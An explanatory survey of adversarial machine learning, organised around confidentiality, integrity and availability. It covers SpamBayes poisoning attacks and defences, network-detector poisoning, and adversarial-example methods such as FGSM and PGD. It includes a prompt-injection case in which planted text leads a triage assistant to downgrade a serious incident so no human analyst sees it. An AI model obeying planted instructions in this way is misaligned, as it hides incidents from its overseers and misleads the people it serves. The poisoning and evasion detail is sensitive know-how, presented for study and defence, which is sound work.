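# Which security properties attacks on machine learning violate: integrity, confidentiality and availability

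## Security policies, the three properties and how a machine-learning system is exposed

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, learns to predict what comes next from vast amounts of text. Attackers mostly have familiar aims, such as getting their spam delivered, obtaining someone's medical records, or getting a free copy of a model that a company charges for.

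Computer security specialists have long sorted attacks by the property they violate: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Researchers have applied the same scheme to machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups attacks on predictive models under the same three headings but uses "privacy" for confidentiality. An action counts as a violation only if it breaks a rule set by a security policy.

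### Policy and mechanism

Bishop, in *An Overview of Computer Security*, defines a security policy as a statement of what is and is not allowed. A security mechanism is any tool or procedure that enforces the policy, such as a demand for proof of identity before someone changes a password. An action can breach security even if no mechanism prevents it. In Bishop's example, a university forbids students to copy one another's homework files, and its computers let each student hide files from the others. Anna leaves her files unprotected and Bill copies them. Bill breached security because copying the files violated the policy.

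Chalmers' *Security Policies*, a set of lecture notes that draws on Bishop, defines a policy more formally, as a division of a system's states into authorized and unauthorized ones. A secure system starts in an authorized state and cannot enter an unauthorized one.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines security policies in terms of whole runs of a program instead of single states. E(S) is the set of all runs that a system S can produce, where each run is a sequence of steps. A policy is a yes-or-no test P on such sets, and S satisfies the policy when P(E(S)) is true. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers rules about who may open which file, as well as rules specific to one application, such as a rule that no customer of an online shop pays for a service that the seller never provides.

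Schneider studied which security policies can be enforced by a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it just before a forbidden step. Firewalls and the access checks in an operating system work this way. A monitor observes one run at a time and cannot see future steps, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails on its own. A run that fails must do so after finitely many steps, and no later step may reverse the failure. "Send no message after reading a file" meets these conditions, because the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. Rules about which user may perform which operation also meet them. A ban on information flow does not, because whether an observer can infer a secret from one run depends on what the program would have done in other runs. Availability does not meet them either if it means that nobody waits forever, since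 any finite wait might still end. A monitor can enforce availability if the policy sets a maximum waiting time.

Written policies are rarely so exact. Bishop asks whether a student who looks through another's directory without copying anything has violated the homework rule, and the rule as written doesn't settle the question. *Security Policies*, a Cambridge text with the same title as the Chalmers notes, criticizes a typical corporate policy that restricts data to staff with a "need-to-know" but doesn't specify who determines that need, or how.

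### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

US federal law defines all three properties. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, including those that protect personal privacy and proprietary information. Bishop gives the example of an encrypted tax return. Even if the cipher is strong, the return loses its confidentiality when someone reads the key as the owner types it in.

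The same statute defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and it includes authenticity in that definition. Bishop illustrates authenticity with a newspaper that prints a White House leak word for word but attributes it to the wrong source, which leaves the content intact but makes its stated origin false.

Availability means timely and reliable access to information and use of it. In Bishop's example, shops check a customer's bank balance before accepting a cheque. An attacker denies them this service by cutting them off from the bank's main server. The shops then turn to a second server, which an accomplice already controls and which approves all of the accomplice's cheques, so the attack on availability enables an attack on integrity.

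The statute also defines an "incident" as either an event that jeopardises any of the three properties without lawful authority, or a violation of law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable-use policies. American law thus allows for violations that fit none of the three properties, and whether machine learning needs such a category is disputed.

*SoK*, an early survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), restated the properties for learned models. Confidentiality concerns the model's structure and parameters and the data used to develop it. An attack on integrity produces outputs or behaviour that the attacker chooses, and an attack on availability prevents users from getting meaningful outputs or using the system's features. The survey defines integrity by what a system does, rather than by whether information has been modified, as the statute does. An attacker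 can change what a system does without modifying anything stored in it.

### The machine-learning pipeline

Papernot and colleagues use the example of a classifier that tells malicious programs from harmless ones. Its developers first collect programs and label each as malicious or benign. They turn every program into a list of numbers x, its features, and choose a family of functions h(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training searches for the θ that makes the average error over the n labelled examples small:

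(1/n) · [loss(h(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here y is the correct label, and the loss measures how far the model's output is from it. The developers then check accuracy on held-out examples. At deployment they usually freeze θ, and the model computes h(x; θ) for each new input, or query, typically returning a probability for every possible label. The larger system then acts on this output. For example, a car stops because its model labels an object as a stop sign, or a network filter blocks an address because its model labels the traffic as an attack. Some systems keep updating θ after deployment, using the inputs they receive.

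Large language models have a longer pipeline, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that several organisations often share the work. One company trains a general model on text from the internet, then adjusts it using example answers and human ratings (fine-tuning). Another company builds a product on it. That product may fetch documents and add them to the model's input alongside the user's question (retrieval-augmented generation). It may also be an agent, which repeatedly calls tools such as a web browser or a command line and reads their results.

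An outsider can reach such a pipeline at several points.

| Stage | Write | Read | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Publish a page that a crawler copies, or send mail that a filter learns from | Public sources that feed the dataset | Add enough bad examples to ruin the model for everyone |
| Training and supply | Alter a third-party model or software library before the developer uses it | Parameters, if the developer publishes them | Alter parameters so that the model fails for everyone |
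| Queries | Send any input that the interface accepts | Answers and confidence scores, with whatever they reveal about data and parameters | Send inputs that take unusual time and energy to process |
| Material fetched during use | Hide instructions in a web page, email or document | Private data that the system then sends out | Hide instructions that set off long, useless work |

Any system that acts on a model's corrupted output spreads the damage. Vassilev and colleagues note that some applications build a command from a language model's answer and execute it without human supervision, so an attacker who controls the answer also controls the command.

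### What the attacker can do and know

A threat model is a description of the goals and capabilities of the attackers a system should withstand. Calling a system "secure" means little without one, because an email filter that withstands a stranger's messages may fail against someone who can edit its training data.

A system's exposure depends partly on when an attack happens. A training-time attack influences what the model learns, through the data, labels, training code or parameters. A deployment-time attack leaves the finished model unchanged and works through its inputs and outputs. Backdoors need both, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later includes it in a query to trigger the hidden behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish control over training examples from control over their labels. Someone who posts photographs online can get them into a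 dataset without controlling how the developers label them.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attacks are more practical because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

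Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives two reasons. First, an insider may leak the model, or someone may recover it from a device that runs it. Second, an attacker who can query the model can train a substitute on its outputs, develop an attack against the substitute, and then use that attack on the original. This works because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

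### Rules about access and rules about behaviour

The Future of Privacy Forum (2019), a privacy think tank, observed that older frameworks for protecting data treated access as the point where harm begins. In information security, that meant someone entering a dataset or network without authorization. Attacks on machine learning often involve no unauthorized access.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, classifies eleven kinds of deliberate attack by whether they violate the traditional technological notion of access or authorization. It judges that four do, including tampering with a model while a customer downloads it and exploiting an ordinary bug in the surrounding software. The other seven, which do not, are the attacks most characteristic of the field: altering an input to get a wrong answer, contaminating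 training data, and recovering private data or a working copy of the model through queries. The catalogue gives much the same reason for each, which is that the attacker needs no special privileges and sends queries just as a legitimate user would. Even contaminating the training data of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, required only a Twitter account.

In their catalogue, Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as the assurance that only authorized parties can modify the system. They classify altered inputs as integrity violations, although the attacker changes only their own query. This classification makes sense only if integrity also covers what the system does with that query.

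Classical security also covers misuse of permitted access. Bishop contrasts a burglar who breaks into a firm's accounting system with the firm's accountant, who moves money to a Swiss bank account and hides the transactions. Good access controls will generally stop the burglar, but Bishop writes that the accountant calls for "very different controls". Many attacks on learned models resemble the accountant's in that they use permitted access. However, an auditor can check a ledger against the rules of bookkeeping, and it is much less clear what standard a model's behaviour could be checked against.

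The same gap appears in recent work on agents. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes an agent that has legitimate access to sensitive data but still violates its user's expectations when it retrieves more data than the task needs or passes it to an unsuitable tool.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) explicitly treats security as dependent on context. Deleting a file, for example, may be legitimate or an attack, depending on who ordered it, which task it serves and where information flows as a result.

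*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant later retrieves, causing it to downgrade a serious incident, which then never reaches a human analyst. The attacker has stolen no password and exploited no server, but the paper proposes counting this as a successful penetration because the attacker induced behaviour that violates an operational objective, here the accurate sorting of incidents. A model's error counts only if an attacker has a feasible path to induce it under a stated threat model. The proposal rightly locates the violation in the assistant's behaviour, but someone must still define accurate sorting for every alert that might arrive.

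Nobody has fully specified a security policy for a learned model. Papernot states the requirement informally, saying that the system should make correct predictions on all valid inputs and do nothing besides its task. Stating this precisely was an open problem in 2018. Privacy already had an exact condition in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a model's behaviour. For correct predictions, even "valid inputs" is hard to define. A range of pixel values defines the set of possible images but not the far smaller set of natural ones, and people use machine learning partly because they cannot describe that set themselves. Schneider's monitor has the same problem. To enforce "the label is correct", it would need a test for correct labels, and anyone who had such a test could use it in place of the model.

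High accuracy on held-back examples does not fill the gap. The standard theoretical guarantee, as Papernot and colleagues present it, concerns average error. Let r(h) be the expected loss of a model h on examples from some distribution D, let h* be the best model in the chosen family, and let ĥ be the model that training finds. With enough training data and a successful search,

Pr(|r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

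so that ĥ is, with high probability, nearly as good on average as the best available. The guarantee assumes that inputs in use come from the same D as the training data, and an attacker is free to choose others. It also permits large errors on rare inputs. In the extreme case a model could score 100% and still be wrong throughout a region where natural inputs never fall.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers could define an attack on an image classifier exactly, as causing a misclassification while changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A general-purpose language model has no single task, and its developers pursue goals such as avoiding harmful output, which has no formal definition. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an output was harmful,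 which Rando and colleagues criticize as circular.

One response is to specify what the surrounding system permits instead of how the model should behave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and placing a monitor between it and everything it can affect, such as files, commands and network connections. The policy then consists of constraints on actions and information flows, much as in classical security, and a forbidden action that the monitor blocks does not count as a violation. The policy is still hard to write. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app performs a fixed set of tasks, whereas an agent receives its task in ordinary language and the task may change along the way. The paper describes checking whether a formal policy captures what the user meant as an open research problem.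 The approach also works only when there is an action to block. It can keep an assistant from sending out a password file, but a road-sign recogniser only returns labels, and a rule about permitted actions would not block a wrong one.

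## A spam filter attacked in two ways

A spam filter has a simpler security policy than most learned models. It must keep spam out of the inbox and let legitimate mail in. Between 2006 and 2011, a group at the University of California, Berkeley used spam filters and network intrusion detectors to work out which security properties an attack on machine learning can violate. In these systems a wrong label is itself a breach of the policy, so the group could define violations by the errors an attacker causes.

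### The Berkeley taxonomy

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks along three axes. The first is influence, which separates causative attacks, made during training, from exploratory attacks, made during deployment. The second is the security violation, either integrity or availability. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks, where any error from a broad class serves the attacker's purpose.

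*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a later paper by the same group, bases the second axis on two goals of a classifier used for security. The integrity goal is to prevent attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to prevent them from interfering with normal operation. A false negative, a harmful input that the classifier labels harmless, violates the integrity goal because the input reaches the assets. A false positive, a harmless input that the classifier labels harmful, violates the availability goal because the classifier itself denies service to a legitimate user.

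Availability attacks were tied less closely to false positives than integrity attacks were to false negatives. In 2006 the group defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes effectively unusable and its administrator may switch it off. By 2010 the group defined it as denial of service, "usually via false positives". Blocking a single legitimate email fits the 2010 definition but not the 2006 one, because it denies someone their mail but hardly makes the filter unusable.

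The 2010 paper illustrates the categories with attacks on a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send innocent messages that reuse the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Replace a spam's telltale words with less common synonyms | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

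Barreno and colleagues also described an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_T for influencing the training data and a procedure A_E for choosing the inputs that the finished model will face.
3. The defender trains on the resulting dataset X and obtains a model f = H(X).
4. The attacker applies A_E, using whatever they know about X and f, to produce a set E of inputs x with correct labels y.
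5. The defender pays the total cost, the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all of E.

In an exploratory attack, the attacker has no A_T. The other two axes determine the cost function C. An integrity attack puts high costs on false negatives, and an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs.

This scoring may explain why the early taxonomy had no place for privacy. An attacker who infers something about the training data from a model's correct answers causes no errors, so the attack adds nothing to the sum. Barreno and colleagues did note in 2006 that someone who knows where a model separates harmful from harmless inputs might infer confidential information about its training data, but they mostly discussed such knowledge as a way to cause errors later. In 2010 they left measuring such leaks to future research, giving the example of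 a spam filter whose treatment of certain keywords reveals who writes to its users and what about.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a third violation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a title the later NIST taxonomy shares. They called it "qualitatively different" from the other two and gave it its own section. By then, differential privacy offered a way to measure privacy violations without counting wrong labels.

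### How SpamBayes scores an email

The group's main test case was SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It labels each email as spam, legitimate ("ham") or unsure. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how outsiders could ruin the filter by sending it mail.

SpamBayes splits emails into tokens, which are mostly words, and computes a score for each token w:

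P(w) = p_S(w) / [p_S(w) + p_H(w)]

In this formula, p_S(w) is the fraction of spam emails in the training set that contain w, and p_H(w) is the fraction of ham emails that do. A word that occurs only in ham scores 0, and one that occurs only in spam scores 1. The filter then smooths the score:

f(w) = [s · x + N(w) · P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain w, x is a default score for unfamiliar words, and s is the weight given to that default. A word that appears in only one or two training emails gets a score near x, while a word that appears in many keeps roughly its own score.

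To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It treats the n remaining tokens as independent pieces of evidence and combines them into a message score I:

I = (1 + a − b) / 2, where a = 1 − F(−2 · Σ log f(w))

F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and b is the same as a except that 1 − f(w) replaces f(w). High token scores push I towards 1. By default, the filter labels an email ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

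Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 5,000 ham emails and 5 of 5,000 spam emails. Before smoothing, its score is

(5/5,000) / (5/5,000 + 50/5,000) ≈ 0.09

so it counts as good evidence that an email is legitimate. An attacker now sends 100 emails containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. There are then 5,100 spam emails, 105 of which contain the word:

(105/5,100) / (105/5,100 + 50/5,000) ≈ 0.67

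The filter now treats the word as evidence of spam, although legitimate senders use it as before. If an email's only significant tokens were ten words like this one, its message score would rise from almost 0 to about 0.84, and the filter would label the email unsure instead of ham.

The spam scores of rare words move much further than those of common ones. The same 100 emails would raise the score of a word found in one ham email and no spam from 0 to 0.99, but would raise the score of a word found in 2,500 ham and 500 spam emails only from 0.17 to 0.19. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the filter's weakness to this difference. Most words are rare, and the next email will probably contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear.

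### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains its filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on the mail it receives. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its headers. The victim always labels the attacker's emails as spam, and this label is correct, so careful labelling does not protect the filter.

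Adding a word to an attack email raises that word's score without affecting the scores of other words, and a message's score never falls when the score of a word in it rises. The best attack email therefore contains every word that might appear in the mail the attacker wants blocked. An attacker who knows only the language of the victim's mail can send a whole dictionary, which the group called the dictionary attack. An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs only the words in that email, which the group called the focused attack.

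Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a similar experiment from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages labelled spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Nelson and colleagues tested the dictionary attack on a filter trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The English dictionary did less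 damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. A simulated attack that used every possible token soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, the emails in the Usenet version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. A defender who checked the length of incoming mail would presumably have noticed them. The group thought attackers could get around such checks but did not test this.

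Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker who controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can, in general, prevent any learner from getting its error rate down to ε. For an error rate of 10%, that fraction is about 9%. The result doesn't guarantee that a learner is safe when the attacker controls less than that fraction, and SpamBayes failed with far less contamination.

For the focused attack, the group used inboxes of 5,000 emails and picked 20 legitimate emails as targets. They imagined a contractor who tries to keep rival bids from reaching a client by sending spam that contains the names of competing companies, their products and their staff. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and sent 300 emails, or 6% of the original inbox size. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, 60% of the targets changed label. The words the attacker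 missed became slightly less suspicious, but not enough to offset the large rise in the spam scores of the guessed words.

Both attacks make the filter block legitimate mail, so the group classed them as availability violations. The contractor wants an email to disappear without anyone noticing, but the spammer who sends a dictionary wants the victim to notice, lose patience and turn the filter off, so that all the spam gets through. The spammer's attack, like Bishop's attack on the bank's server, violates availability in order to violate integrity.

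Attackers can also train SpamBayes to let spam in directly. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns to accept the innocent message, it will also accept the spam. The difficulty is getting the victim to label the innocent message as legitimate. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added an attack on SpamBayes that did put spam in the victim's inbox.

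### Two defences for the filter

The group's first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter trains on it. The defender trains one small filter without the email and one with it, then compares the two on a set of labelled emails. If the email causes substantially more errors, the defender leaves it out of the training set. In the 2010 version, the defender repeats the comparison on several random samples and rejects an email if its average effect is more than three standard deviations worse than that of a typical email.

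Barreno and colleagues tested RONI on inboxes of about 1,000 emails, 1% of which were attack emails. The figures below are the share of legitimate mail that the filter still labelled as legitimate. For the focused attacks, they cover only the targeted emails.

| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 95% |
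| Focused, half the words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all the words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI caught every dictionary email, because an email that contains a whole dictionary worsens the filter's classification of almost any test message. It removed only a quarter of the focused attack emails, even when the attacker knew every word of the target, because a focused email affects the classification of one future message, which probably resembles nothing in the defender's test set.

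The defence has other drawbacks. It discarded about 3% of the ordinary mail in the training set, although this raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary emails make the filter less accurate. In the group's unoptimized version, training took about a hundred times as long. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, since these look unlike the spam the filter was trained on.

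The second defence, by Nelson and colleagues, leaves the attack emails in place and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam may still score higher than ham even when both score too high. The defender trains a filter on half of the training set, scores the other half, and picks new thresholds that separate the two classes there. For a candidate threshold t, the defender computes

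g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

and sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, or at 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower unsure band.

With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, however strong the dictionary attack, and labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up just 1% of the inbox. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the email program does with unsure messages. Some programs leave them in the inbox, so the user gets the spam too. Others move them to a separate folder, where the user has to search through the spam for legitimate messages.

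### A poisoned network detector

The same group also poisoned a detector to make it miss attacks. The detector watches a backbone network for unusual surges in traffic, such as those from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used data from Abilene, an American research network. Every five minutes, the detector receives the traffic volumes on 54 links.

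The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Four directions captured most of the variation in normal traffic. The detector splits each new measurement into a part that lies along these directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. Nobody labels the training data. The detector treats all of last week's traffic as normal, except any anomalies it caught.

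The attacker plans to send a flood along one route through the network. In the week before, they add junk traffic to that route, and add more when the route is already busy, so that its traffic varies more. Since PCA picks its directions by variance, its directions tilt towards the route, and much of the flood then looks like normal variation.

When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. When junk in the training data increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 24%. Huang and colleagues later reported a rise from 3.67% to 28% for the same amount of junk traffic. An attacker could also start with less junk and add a little more each week, so that the detector, retrained each week, accepted most of the new junk as normal. With traffic growing by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

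Slow poisoning works partly because the detector forgets old data every week. Barreno and colleagues had analysed a simpler detector that forgets nothing. It treats any point within a distance R of the average of its training data as normal, and retrains on every point it accepts. The attacker's best strategy is to keep placing points at the edge of the normal region, in the direction they want it to move. If the detector starts with N points, the k-th attack point moves the average by R/(N + k). Adding up these steps shows that moving the region by D times its radius takes at least

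M ≥ N · (e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 initial points, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the region by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. The price of this protection, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that a detector that never discards old data also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes in traffic.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) instead changed how the detector measures variation. They replaced variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a median-based measure and chose a new alarm threshold to suit it. Moderate poisoning brought the original detector close to random guessing but had little effect on the new one. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well.

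*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) classifies this poisoning as an integrity attack because its goal is false negatives. The poisoning violates the detector's integrity, but the flood it hides is a classic attack on the victim's availability, so the classification depends on the system in question.

### Violations defined by error type

Suppose a company uses SpamBayes to build a public archive of spam for researchers, and its policy is to keep private letters out of it. Legitimate mail is now the harmful class. The same dictionary attack emails would produce the same word scores and the same wrong labels, but the violation would be different. A letter labelled as spam is a false positive and an availability violation in an inbox. In the archive, it is a false negative and an integrity violation, because a harmful item got past the filter. Disguised spam violates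 the integrity of an inbox but the availability of the archive, which loses an item it should have received.

The filter's formulas treat spam and ham almost symmetrically. Swapping the two classes in the formula for P(w) changes the score to 1 − P(w) and, if the default score is a neutral 0.5, changes the message score from I to 1 − I. Only the thresholds differ, since an email counts as spam if it scores above 0.9 and as ham if it scores 0.15 or less. Which property an error violates therefore depends on the operator's policy, so two operators running identical software can classify the same attack differently.

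The type of error is also a poor guide to how an attack works. Barreno and colleagues discuss two attacks by Newsome, Karp and Song on Polygraph, a virus detector. Both attacks add irrelevant features to the malicious samples used for training. One of Polygraph's learning methods looks for features that all malicious samples share, so it learns to treat a sample as a virus only if it has the irrelevant features. The attacker then sends a virus without them, which gets through and violates integrity. Another method weighs each feature separately, so it starts blocking harmless traffic that has those features, which violates availability.

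The security property an attack violates is also a poor guide to which defences will stop it. The dictionary and focused attacks both violate availability, yet RONI stopped the dictionary attack completely and mostly failed against the focused one. The attacks' specificity made the difference, because a defender can measure harm to mail in general much more easily than harm to one email that has not arrived yet.

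An attack can reduce availability even when the filter makes no errors. If a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, bounced messages and angry replies fill the victim's inbox. These are not spam, so a filter that lets them through has labelled them correctly. Barreno and colleagues also mention that attackers could delay mail by sending many images that take a filter a long time to process.

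If integrity instead means that nobody steers a system's behaviour without authority, the dictionary attack also violates integrity, because an outsider has changed the filter's word scores. The lost mail is a consequence of that change. On this definition, all the poisoning attacks in this section violate the integrity of a learned model, and they differ in how the altered model affects the people who rely on it. The error-based definition describes those effects, which are often what an operator cares about most, but leaves out the tampering common to all these attacks.

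The distinction also works only if one class is harmful and the other harmless. Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to two classes and left larger numbers of classes for later work. Even SpamBayes's "unsure" label fits awkwardly. When a road-sign recogniser mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the error is neither a false positive nor a false negative.

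## Adversarial examples: the integrity of a single prediction

The operator of a road-sign recogniser wants it to label every sign correctly, including signs that someone has tampered with. An attacker can defeat this goal one input at a time with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model mislabels them. The alteration may be too small for a person to see.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported such inputs for deep neural networks, the layered models used for modern image recognition. The networks classified ordinary test images well, yet almost every one of those images had a near-identical copy that they misclassified. The paper tentatively explained this by comparing adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set might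 never include an adversarial example even if one lies next to every test image.

### How attackers find them

Training searches for parameters θ that make a model's loss small. An attacker can run the search the other way, keeping θ fixed and looking for a change δ to the input x that makes the loss large:

maximise loss(h(x + δ; θ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and ε is the limit on that change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, which means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

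There are far too many possible changes to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each number. Developers already compute gradients to train networks, and the same procedure works for inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

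x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The attack moves every number by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. The limit applies to each number separately, so there is no reason to move any number by less, however weakly it affects the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

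The gradient changes as the image moves, so a single large step can miss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack called projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
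3. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 starting points on five images from each of their two datasets. The runs produced many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated points with far higher loss.

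### A linear example

The simplest case is a model that multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight and adds up the results. If the total score is positive, the model chooses one label, and if it is negative, the other. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each feature by 0.1. They raise the features with positive weights and lower the rest, so every change pushes the score the same way:

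1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

An input that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and gets the other label. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of that label rises from 38% to 62%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. A model can therefore handle noise well and still fail against an attacker. The effect grows with the number of features. With 100,000 features of the same weight, changing each one by 0.001 could move the score by 1.0.

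Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness in a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The fast gradient sign attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks share this weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train.

Later evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that a network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Many tiny changes can add up to a wrong label in a linear model, but deep networks may have other weaknesses too.

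### Which policy the attacker breaks

An adversarial example changes no stored file and needs only access the system permits. It therefore violates integrity only if the security policy covers the model's answers, and such a policy must define which answers are correct.

Researchers avoid defining the right answer for every possible image by starting from images that people have already labelled. If x is an image with the correct label y, they require the model to give the same label to everything close to it:

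label(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a way of propagating labels. A person labels one image, and a program can then use that label to check the model's answers on a vast number of neighbouring images that nobody has looked at. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which it labels the image and all these neighbours correctly.

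A monitor of the kind Schneider studied could not enforce this rule by checking answers as they come out, because it would have only the altered image and no way to identify the original for comparison. Like a ban on information flow, the rule concerns how a system behaves across several runs. Defenders therefore have to train the model to follow it, or prove something about all the images near the one they receive.

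The rule also combines a policy with a threat model, since ε both limits what the attacker may do and defines when the model has failed. If an attacker gets a wrong label by changing an image by more than ε, the model has not broken the rule.

### Adversarial training

The most successful practical defence trains the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a problem with two layers:

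minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over allowed δ of loss(h(x + δ; θ), y)]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the developer takes a batch of training images, attacks each one using the current parameters, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and repeats this with the next batch. The developer must compute new attacks each time because the parameters keep changing.

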